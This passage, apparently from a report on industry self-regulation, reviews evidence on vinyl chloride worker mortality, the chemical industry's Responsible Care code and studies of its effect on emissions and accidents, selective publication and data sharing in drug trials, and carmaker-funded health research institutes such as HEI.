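The association had also hired a research firm, Tabershaw-Cooper Associates, to compare death rates among vinyl chloride workers with those of American men in general. In 1974 the firm reported that the workers' overall death rate was 75 percent of what was expected, and that no cause of death showed a statistically significant excess. But it mentioned that several cancers were more common than expected among the most heavily exposed workers.

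Many of the workers in the study had joined the industry only a year or two earlier, and cancers caused by a chemical often take fifteen years or more to appear. Critics at NIOSH said the study also missed about 75 percent of the workers with the longest exposure. The companies may have contributed to this, since several had asked the researchers in 1973 not to contact former employees directly.

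The other problem is the healthy worker effect. People who are seriously ill or disabled often can't hold a factory job, but they still count in national death rates. A workforce therefore usually looks healthier than the general population, even if the job is harming some workers. Soffritti and colleagues estimate that workers with no occupational cancer risk would die of cancer at about 75 to 80 percent of the national rate.

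Suppose that national rates predict 20 cancer deaths among a plant's long-serving workers and 30 occur, an excess of 50 percent. The study also includes a larger group of recent recruits, for whom national rates predict 40 deaths but only 30 occur because the recruits were healthy when hired. The combined total is 60 deaths against 60 expected, and the excess disappears.

*NIOSH Testimony by J. K. Wagoner* (Wagoner, 1974), given to a Senate subcommittee that August, describes NIOSH's own study of workers at two plants. The study counted only the 930 men who had worked with vinyl chloride for at least five years and had started at least ten years earlier. Among them were 31 cancer deaths where national rates predicted 19.74, an excess of 57 percent, and nearly twelve times the expected deaths from liver cancer. Total deaths were close to the expected number, at 109 against 105, so a study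 of overall mortality alone would have missed the excess cancer deaths.

Two plants is a small sample, and NIOSH had deliberately chosen old ones. But the researchers assumed that 285 men they could not trace were alive, and they also compared workers with the general population. Both choices would tend to make the excess look smaller than it was.

Some critics of the industry also overstated their case. *Regulatory status of polyvinyl chloride, 1980*, which defended the industry, pointed out that a predicted epidemic of cancer had not appeared. A registry kept by ICI counted 103 liver angiosarcomas among exposed workers worldwide between 1974 and 1983, a serious toll but far from an epidemic in the general population. But the six years to 1980 were too short to rule out cancers that take fifteen or more to develop.

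The evidence on brain cancer is less clear. At an association meeting in March 1980, someone said of brain cancer that "we may find out what we do not want to know". In 1991 Wong and co-workers reported an excess of brain cancer among vinyl chloride workers in an industry-funded study. Two years later two of them published a retraction, which Soffritti and colleagues say the industry requested. Wong denied that anyone had pressured him. In 2008 the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not find strong evidence of a link, so the retraction may have been correct, but readers have less reason to trust a correction that the funder asked for.

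### Toxicologists and their association

The scientists who first argued for 50 ppm worked for or advised the industry. Rowe at Dow and Smyth at Union Carbide had doubted the 500 ppm limit by 1959, Scala at Esso had tried to lower it, and three members of the association's committee had voted to accept the Michigan report. But their employers made the decisions, and a lower limit would raise costs and threaten sales of food packaging and aerosols. The least willing members could also hold back the rest, as with the carmakers' joint statements.

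Dow did more than its competitors to limit exposure, but it did not consistently dissent from them. Its limit was 50 ppm, a tenth of the industry's, and in 1974 Dow urged everyone to adopt it. It also signed the secrecy agreement, however, and in March 1973 a Dow employee wrote that the industry must obtain data "to refute, or to explain" the European results. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the hygienists' committee on exposure limits, wrote that the committee had settled on 200 ppm with Rowe present and that Dow apparently had no new evidence against the figure. Dow's limit did not prove safe either. The company reported no angiosarcoma among its workers at 50 ppm, according to Time's *Of Mice and Men*, but the association's mouse study found the cancer at that concentration.

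Outsiders learned about these disagreements gradually. In 1974 the association published its own chronology of vinyl chloride research, which Clark cited. He knew that the Michigan researchers had recommended 50 ppm and wrote that "nothing was done", but he did not mention the vote. Lawsuits by injured workers later revealed the internal papers. EWG, an environmental campaign group, now holds about 10,000 pages from vinyl chloride companies and more than 25,000 pages of the association's minutes.

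## The chemical industry's safety code, Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide belonged to the association whose members had kept the vinyl chloride results secret, which was by then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association. In October 1988 the association adopted a safety code called Responsible Care and required every member to accept it. American law requires most large chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could later compare members' emissions with those of nonmembers.

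### What members promised

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company lost public support when a careless one had an accident. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) calls this shared reputation a commons, like a fishery that each boat can overfish at the others' expense.

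The association had another reason to want its members to behave better. Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the association, wrote in 2006 that its lobbying worked better when members performed well.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The fourth principle committed them to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public, which the vinyl chloride producers had avoided doing in 1973. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and relations with neighbours.

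Responsible Care's codes prescribed procedures and let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

### Who checked

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, members at first had no deadline, and only the consultant who added up the scores knew how any one of them was doing. In 1996 the board told members to finish by the end of 1999 and began giving a committee the names of those that were behind. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send them the ranking.

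From the mid-1990s a company could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to review its systems. The team would confirm, for example, that the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not that the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

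In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

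### What happened to a member that fell short

The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code. In practice, staff and board members contacted companies that fell behind and offered help, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but by 2000 the association had expelled none.

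Antitrust law partly explains this, since it limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another. A trade association also depends on dues, and a member under pressure can leave. But the law did not rule out expulsion altogether. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, which represents the companies that store and deliver chemicals, adopted a similar code in 1991 and expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies for outside review. It later removed nine more that refused an on-site audit, but would not name them.

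The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. The manufacturers who supplied them were already inspecting them, as Responsible Care required, and could stop dealing with a distributor that failed. One common audit was also less trouble than dozens of separate ones. The manufacturers faced no comparable threat until 1999, when Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certified environmental management systems.

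SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports that 21 state legislators have since asked the manufacturers' association to expel three makers of flame retardants, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL, whose conduct they considered a breach of the code.

### King and Lenox's comparison of emissions

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that plants must report each year. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

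The database covers both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring, so a total of pounds emitted would have been misleading. The study therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of the accidental spill that a company must report to the government. If the threshold is one pound for one chemical and 5,000 pounds for another, a pound of the first counts 5,000 times as much. The study then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that estimate.

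Companies with high emissions for their size and branch were more likely to be members in 1990, as were large, well-known companies and those in dirtier branches of the industry.

Between 1990 and 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of the usual spread in firms' yearly changes, and it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That method is a poor test here because it relies on firms that joined or left the code during those six years, and few did. King and Lenox warned against asserting too strongly that the code did harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped.

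The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. In the study's main model, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

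### Why a code without penalties attracts polluters

King and Lenox argue that the code suffered from adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme to attract the members most likely to harm it. A company with a poor record expects lawsuits, inspections and protests, and membership offers some protection against all three. After an accident, for instance, a member can tell a court that it followed accepted industry practice.

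Suppose dues and paperwork cost a company $300,000 a year, and membership spares a dirty company $1 million in trouble but a clean one only $200,000. The dirty company joins, and the clean one stays out. If the association expelled members that did not clean up, and cleaning up cost $2 million a year, the dirty company would stay out too. The public would then have more reason to trust members, and clean companies would have more reason to pay for membership.

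A second problem is moral hazard. A company has less reason to spend money on pollution control once membership has eased the pressure on it.

Neither problem explains why the careful companies stayed. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) reasons that firms such as Dow and DuPont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they gained from the code even while other members did little to follow it. He also describes a comparison he and Nash made of four trade association codes covering more than 4,000 firms. The associations that had expelled members avoided adverse selection, and the others did not. Four codes are too few to show that expulsion caused the difference.

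### Allowing for the choice to join

Companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members can't separate the code's effect from existing differences between the two groups. The code will look less effective than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, and more effective if they join because they were going to cut it anyway.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but have no other connection with the outcome, in this case pollution at a particular plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes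 a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Another instrument was membership of the association before the code existed, which could not have been a response to the code.

The published sample covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase offset roughly four years of decline.

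The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not lower its cleanup costs in Louisiana, which is doubtful for a company with its own engineers. The study includes statistical checks on its instruments, but these can miss a flaw that all the instruments share. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in several.

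The association could have truthfully advertised another comparison in the draft. Between 1990 and 2000, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year, against 2.6 percent for non-members. Members look worse only when compared with plants of similar size, business and past pollution. That comparison is fairer because a very dirty plant can often make large, cheap cuts that a cleaner one made years ago.

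### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, looked at 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

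A code without penalties could plausibly do more to reduce accidents than pollution. An explosion wrecks the owner's equipment and halts production, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Companies that already want fewer explosions will use good advice from their competitors, which they could get at the thousands of meetings the association held each year. The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010, either because only the early members gained or because other companies caught up.

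### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, decided to make every member submit to outside audits. According to Phillips, its reasons included outside calls for independent oversight and the fact that the law had caught up with much of the code. In 1988, 87 percent of the code went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25 percent did. Some members objected to the cost, others feared a "robotic process focused on paperwork", and some doubted that such systems improved performance at all.

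The research probably added to the pressure. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry resisted the findings at first, then changed the programme's leadership and introduced outside verification and a way to discipline members.

Members had to complete their first audits between 2005 and 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that accredited auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that a company had systems for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them. Certification did not require any particular level of emissions.

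In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They measured how emissions at members' plants changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at non-members' plants, which removes anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new law, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

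The most likely reason is what the auditors were asked to check, since a plant can keep excellent records of emissions that never fall. Timing may also have hidden some benefit. The association announced the audits three years before they became compulsory, and more than 60 percent of members had already been through the voluntary reviews, so some may have improved before 2005. Neither study rules out an effect too small to detect. King cites his later finding that members had become more likely to adopt management systems that reduced toxic waste, but it appeared in 2005, before most members had completed an audit.

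### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council publishes results every year, and they are almost always good. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent, greenhouse gas intensity by 14 percent and sulphur oxide intensity by 39 percent. The members supply the data, and the council gives no figures for non-members.

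Intensity means emissions per unit of output, so it can fall while total emissions rise. If a company makes 20 percent more chemicals and cuts its intensity by 14 percent, it emits about 3 percent more in total.

The measures also change. A year earlier, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) had reported sulphur oxides as emissions rather than intensity. It had also shown hazardous air pollutants 2 percent higher than in 2017, whereas the newer figure is 6 percent lower. The association attributed the rise partly to a 14 percent increase in the number of facilities reporting. Its *Protecting the Environment* includes a note with the newer figure about changes in the scope and collection of the data. Readers can't tell how much of the difference came from cleaner plants and how much from the new way of counting. The association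 did publish the increase, though, and the revised sulphur figure was less favourable than the old one.

Similar choices affected the early results. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated its members' 1993 emissions from a survey of 55 companies, which accounted for 90 percent of the total, according to its 1990s question-and-answer sheet, *Responsible Care Communication*. It measured progress from 1987, the first year of the federal database, although the Environmental Protection Agency had chosen 1988 because it doubted the quality of the 1987 data.

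The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) puts members' worker safety rate at five times better than that of American manufacturing overall. Non-member chemical plants would be a more useful comparison, because workers in other industries face different hazards. The association has since announced a third straight year of record low injury rates, according to BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record low employee safety*. Injury rates count every recordable injury, most of them minor, and are a poor measure of the risk of another disaster like Bhopal.

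### What an observer could infer from membership

In the 1990s, membership in Responsible Care suggested that a company's plants were somewhat dirtier than similar plants elsewhere, the opposite of what the association wanted people to think. People might also reasonably have expected fewer accidents at those plants. Membership did not show whether a company was a leader or a laggard, because the association kept the scores private. Resignations were just as hard to interpret, since a company might have left to escape the code or to save money on dues.

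After 2007, membership also meant that an auditor had found the required management systems in place. Neighbours still had to look up a plant's emissions in the federal database, where non-members' figures were just as easy to find. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could have done their study in most other industries, because few have to report so much. AI companies have also formed bodies with conditions of membership, but no public database records how often each company's models cause harm.

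## Drug company associations and unpublished clinical trials

King and Lenox could test the chemical makers' code because the government held emissions figures that the association did not control. Drug researchers can check against a similar record. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application, state in advance how it will measure the results, and later submit the raw data. For a long time, no comparable rules governed what companies sent to medical journals, where doctors read about drugs. The drug industry's trade associations joined the argument over unpublished trials in 2013, when Europe's regulator proposed to open its own files to the public.

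### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They looked for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer, by certified letter as a last resort.

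The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and 24 negative. It considered the other 12 questionable, in most cases because the drug had failed on the main outcome but done well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's view | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
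| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 articles, 48 (94 percent) reported success, compared with a 51 percent success rate in the FDA's files.

In each of the trials behind the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the measure the company had named in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two placed it below a more favourable one. No one has shown that any of the articles contained invented figures. A trial that records patients' symptoms in several ways will often produce at least one good result by chance, which is why the FDA requires companies to choose the measure in advance.

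Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size for each drug, which is the difference between the drug and placebo divided by the spread in patients' scores. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated the benefit by 32 percent. On a depression scale where patients' scores typically vary by 8 points, the drugs would beat placebo by 3.3 points according to the journals and by 2.5 points according to the FDA's data. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so editors could not reasonably have dismissed them as too small.

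The study could not determine who was responsible. Companies may have failed to submit unfavourable trials, or journals may have rejected them. Rejection could explain a missing article, but it does not easily explain why a published one left out the planned measure. None of this required a trade association, because a drug company usually tests its own product and can decide alone not to publish a trial. The chemical makers, by contrast, had paid jointly for the Michigan study and needed a committee vote to change it.

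*Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of the literature, found examples of such bias in 40 conditions and about 50 treatments. Antidepressants may be a worse case than most, since similar comparisons of schizophrenia and anxiety drugs found less bias, so the 32 percent figure shouldn't be applied to medicine as a whole.

### How much funding changes the results

Turner and colleagues compared each trial with its own published version, so they did not measure the funding effect. Lundh and four co-authors measured it in 2017 in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. The review drew on 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

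Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether funding affected those findings.

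The reviewers also checked whether company-funded studies were done badly. They found no difference on the standard items used to judge a trial, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, how many patients they lost track of, and whether they reported all their outcomes. The company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks could not explain the gap.

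A checklist of this kind covers only the studies the reviewer has, so it cannot reveal unpublished trials. It also doesn't assess the choices made before a trial starts. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's and still randomise and blind its patients perfectly. According to Medical Xpress, Lundh and colleagues mentioned the framing of questions, the design of studies and "spin" in the conclusions as possible routes to bias.

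Company-funded trials could also succeed more often without any bias, because companies may fund drugs that already look promising while universities test longer shots. But this can't explain why, in the same review, the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their own findings less often than those of other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83. Agreement is judged within each study, so it doesn't depend on how promising the drug was.

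Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias. Counting it would be crude, since many sponsored trials are sound, but the ratios reflect something that the existing tools don't measure.

### Registration and the reporting law

The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it beforehand. Registrations rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post a summary of the results, generally within a year of collecting the main data. The law does not cover the earliest trials in people, known as phase 1, or studies that only observe patients.

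*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals had published all 15. Journals plainly reported the disappointing results of 7 of the other 15 trials (47 percent), compared with roughly a tenth for the older drugs. They still overstated the average benefit, but by half as much as for the older drugs.

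Six of the 30 trials were never published in a journal, and none of the six had a number in a public registry. All 22 trials with a number were published in some form, although two unfavourable ones appeared only in a combined analysis that used a different statistical method and came out positive. This is weak evidence that researchers find it harder to withhold a trial's results once the public knows the trial exists, because five of the six missing trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, and lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing companies to publish.

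Compliance with the law is still poor. In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6 percent of trials past their deadline had no results in the registry, Applied Clinical Trials reported. On March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. "Far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results," FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in the agency's announcement. The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but Turner and his co-authors noted that it had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. In October the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

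Universities and hospitals have a worse record of reporting trial results than companies do, though Makary blamed companies that worry about their share price. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* examined 29,377 registered trials and found results for 74 percent of company-sponsored trials and 46 percent of the rest. Some researchers presumably never get around to writing up their results, so a missing result in the registry is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that someone hid bad news.

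The law appears to help even when nobody is fined. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results in the registry for 46 percent of the universities' trials, compared with 77 percent in an earlier study of trials covered by the federal rules. Europe also has a reporting law, but in June 2026 the campaign group TranspariMED cited a study in which half of European drug trials lacked the required results.

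### Europe's plan to publish the files

A registry entry only summarizes a trial. The clinical study reports that a company submits when it applies to sell a drug describe how it ran each trial and what it found, and they often exceed 1,000 pages. In 2007 two Danish academics pressed the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for more openness about 15 trials. According to Jack (2013), in *Big Pharma, Big Data*, that dispute eventually led to a plan to publish such material routinely. The agency released a draft policy in June 2013, while European legislators were separately writing a new law on clinical trials.

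Two companies, AbbVie and InterMune, had already sued to stop the agency from releasing information about their own trials. The European Court of Justice later ordered a rehearing of their request for an interim injunction and required them to explain why particular data should stay secret, instead of claiming confidentiality in general, according to a post on The BMJ's website.

The two main drug company associations opposed the agency's plan on behalf of the whole industry. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) had 40 large companies and 33 national associations as members. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represented the leading American firms.

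### The leaked memo

On July 21, 2013, the *Guardian* reported on an EFPIA memo leaked by an employee of an unnamed drug company. The trade publication eyeforpharma later printed the memo, with the names removed, in *UPDATED Exclusive*. The memo described a campaign, approved by the boards of both associations, that would begin by "mobilising patient groups to express concern about the risk to public health" from unscientific reuse of trial data. The associations would also work with scientific societies, find allies in other industries that worried about trade secrets, and build a network of academics who could counter misuse of the data.

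The memo also covered legal and legislative plans. A Pfizer employee was to lead the associations' joint intervention in the AbbVie case, which would bring the wider industry into one company's lawsuit. The associations wanted legislators to delete a passage stating that clinical study reports do not in general contain confidential commercial information. That passage would make it harder for a company to argue that a whole report was secret.

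Richard Bergström, EFPIA's director general, said the *Guardian* had taken the memo out of context. He said the associations were about to announce a commitment to share data and needed support for it, and that words like "mobilise" were "sort of industry standard". eyeforpharma called the memo quite benign. Ian Sample, the *Guardian*'s reporter, replied that he had asked EFPIA which groups it was mobilising and why, and had received only a general statement. Some recipients of the memo told Sample they were uncomfortable with the strategy.

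The associations had decided what concern the patients should express before asking them. This is a problem even though associations often consult patient groups and patients may have real worries about who sees their records. Patients have more credibility on this subject than drug companies, and an official who heard the warning from a patient group might not have known that it came from the associations.

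The European Patients' Forum, which represents patients with chronic diseases, denied having been mobilised. Its *EPF Statement* (2013), published the day after the story, said that the forum had consistently called for the publication of all results and knew of no genuine patient group that would take another position. PharmaTimes reported at the time that it was unclear how far the campaign had got. The memo therefore documents a plan, but no one has shown that any group carried it out.

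### Patient privacy and commercial secrets

The associations gave several reasons for limiting access. Privacy is the strongest when applied to participant-level data, meaning individual patients' records with names removed. Age, country and treatment dates alone may be enough to identify someone with a rare disease. Researchers who favour more sharing also accept the need for safeguards, and often work with such records inside a secure system that blocks downloads.

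Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold a clinical study report, because the company can black out the passages that identify patients. The remaining reason is commercial secrecy, and the memo's writer objected that publishing reports on withdrawn or unsuccessful applications could "undermine future commercial viability of product". The concern is understandable, since a company may improve a drug and apply again, and its rivals would meanwhile learn from its mistakes for free. But these applications are also likely to include unfavourable trials, and researchers who never hear about a failed experiment may repeat it on new patients.

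John Castellani, PhRMA's president, wrote that releasing millions of pages without context could lead to "second guessing of the expert decisions of national regulators worldwide". People do sometimes analyze complicated data carelessly, and a false alarm can persuade patients to stop taking a useful drug. But the same argument would justify withholding the regulator's reviews that Turner and colleagues needed to find the distortion in the antidepressant literature.

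### The sharing principles

On July 24, three days after the *Guardian*'s story, the two associations issued joint principles that would take effect in January 2014. Members promised to share participant-level data and full study reports with qualified researchers who applied for them, and to publish synopses of study reports once a regulator had approved the drug. They also repeated an earlier commitment to submit the results of all phase 3 trials, the large final tests, to journals whatever the outcome.

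The leaked memo shows that EFPIA's board had already approved the draft and the associations had scheduled the announcement for that week, so this was not the about-face that RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation, called it. The principles were part of the same campaign, and Bergström described them in EFPIA's press release as "a responsible alternative" to what European officials were proposing.

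The main difference was that anyone might read a report under the agency's plan, while under the principles a researcher had to apply to the company that owned it. Doshi, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *EFPIA-PhRMA's principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood* that press coverage had made the principles look more progressive than they were, including on the use of outside panels to judge requests. The promise of synopses also covered only approved drugs, which left out the failed applications that the memo's writer had wanted to protect.

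The associations did not stop the European plan. The EMA adopted its final policy in October 2014 and began publishing reports two years later. It suspended most of this work in 2018 for lack of resources, and later resumed it.

### What auditors found

Independent researchers have since checked how well companies kept their promise to share participant-level data, which no American or European law requires. *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines* (Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues, 2022) examined 304 company-sponsored trials behind 115 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved since 2011. The researchers asked the companies about every trial whose status was not already public. Outside researchers could apply for the data from 136 trials, or 45 percent. A 2018 audit of a broader sample had found that data were available for only 15 percent of trials, and for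 none of the cancer trials.

Researchers could apply for data from 48 percent of trials by members of the two associations, compared with 26 percent of trials by other companies. Modi and colleagues credited the 2013 principles with prompting the improvement and advised companies to join. That goes further than their evidence, because members tend to be large and the audit didn't separate the effect of membership from the effect of size. The 20 companies with the highest revenue had almost the same advantage over smaller ones, at 49 percent compared with 29 percent.

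The most common reason for refusing access, given for 89 of the 168 closed trials, was that the trial was still running. But 59 of those 89 had already finished collecting their main data. Patients were taking the drugs based on results that outsiders couldn't reanalyse. Researchers could apply for data from fewer than a tenth of the trials of nivolumab and pembrolizumab, two of the best-selling cancer drugs in the world.

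Companies differed much more from one another than members did from non-members. Amgen, AstraZeneca, Boehringer Ingelheim, Pfizer and Sanofi opened more than three-quarters of their trials to applications, while Astellas, Bristol Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck Sharp & Dohme and Teva opened fewer than a tenth. When POZ, a magazine about HIV, checked in 2013, GlaxoSmithKline was the only major drug company listed as a supporter of AllTrials, a campaign for the publication of all trial results. Its support was compatible with opening so few trials, since a company can publish every result and still keep its patients' records closed. But a researcher could not have used a company's association membership or its support for a campaign to predict whether it would share the data from a particular trial.

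## Two diesel research institutes paid for by carmakers

Carmakers have twice paid a separate institute to study how exhaust affects people's health, whereas drug companies still ran and owned the trials that their associations promised to be open about. In the United States, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) has drawn its core funding from both the government and vehicle makers since 1980. In Germany, the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector (EUGT, from its German initials) relied on industry money alone from 2007 until it closed in 2017. Both hired the same New Mexico laboratory to study modern diesel exhaust, so we can compare how they treated the same scientists.

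### How the Health Effects Institute works

HEI grew out of talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of car companies. The carmakers' earlier joint programme on smog had ended in an antitrust suit, and neither the EPA nor the carmakers had much reason to accept the other's science. According to the Health Effects Institute (2025), the founders wanted "trusted impartial science" on vehicle emissions that both could use.

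The EPA and the vehicle makers contribute balanced shares of the core budget of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The agency granted HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HEI's sponsors have also included trade associations such as the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation.

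According to the Health Effects Institute's (HEI) own outline of its governance, sponsors have a say only in who sits on its board. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. A research committee chooses studies by open competition, and a review committee, which had no part in choosing them, examines the results. HEI publishes every result, favourable or not, along with the review committee's commentary.

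A carmaker that dislikes a finding therefore has no committee vote through which to change it, unlike the chemical makers who rewrote the Michigan report. The EPA has interests too, because a regulator that has proposed a rule wants evidence to support it. If HEI leaned towards one funder, the other would have a reason to complain and could use its funding as leverage.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

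HEI's best-known work began with two studies by other researchers. In 1993 a Harvard team reported on 8,111 adults it had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After allowing for smoking, weight and other differences, the team found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. Two years later, researchers using the American Cancer Society's records on about 550,000 adults in 151 metropolitan areas found a death rate 17 percent higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted.

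The EPA relied heavily on both studies in 1997, when it set the first American limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. Industry groups objected that such expensive rules should not be based on data that outsiders could not inspect. The Harvard team would not share its records because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Both positions were reasonable. Harvard and the cancer society asked HEI to arrange a reanalysis by people who could see the records but would keep them confidential.

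An expert panel appointed by HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the computer files against samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the published calculations. It found a few mistakes, including programming errors that had left out some participants or part of their follow-up. Correcting them raised the Harvard figure from 26 to 28 percent and the cancer society figure from 17 to 18 percent.

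Krewski's team then tried other statistical models and added information the original researchers had not used, such as people's jobs and each city's income, climate and other pollutants. In its 2000 report, the team broadly upheld both studies. But the link between particles and deaths was much weaker among people educated beyond high school. In the cancer society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and accounting for it weakened the association with particles. This left some doubt about which pollutant was responsible.

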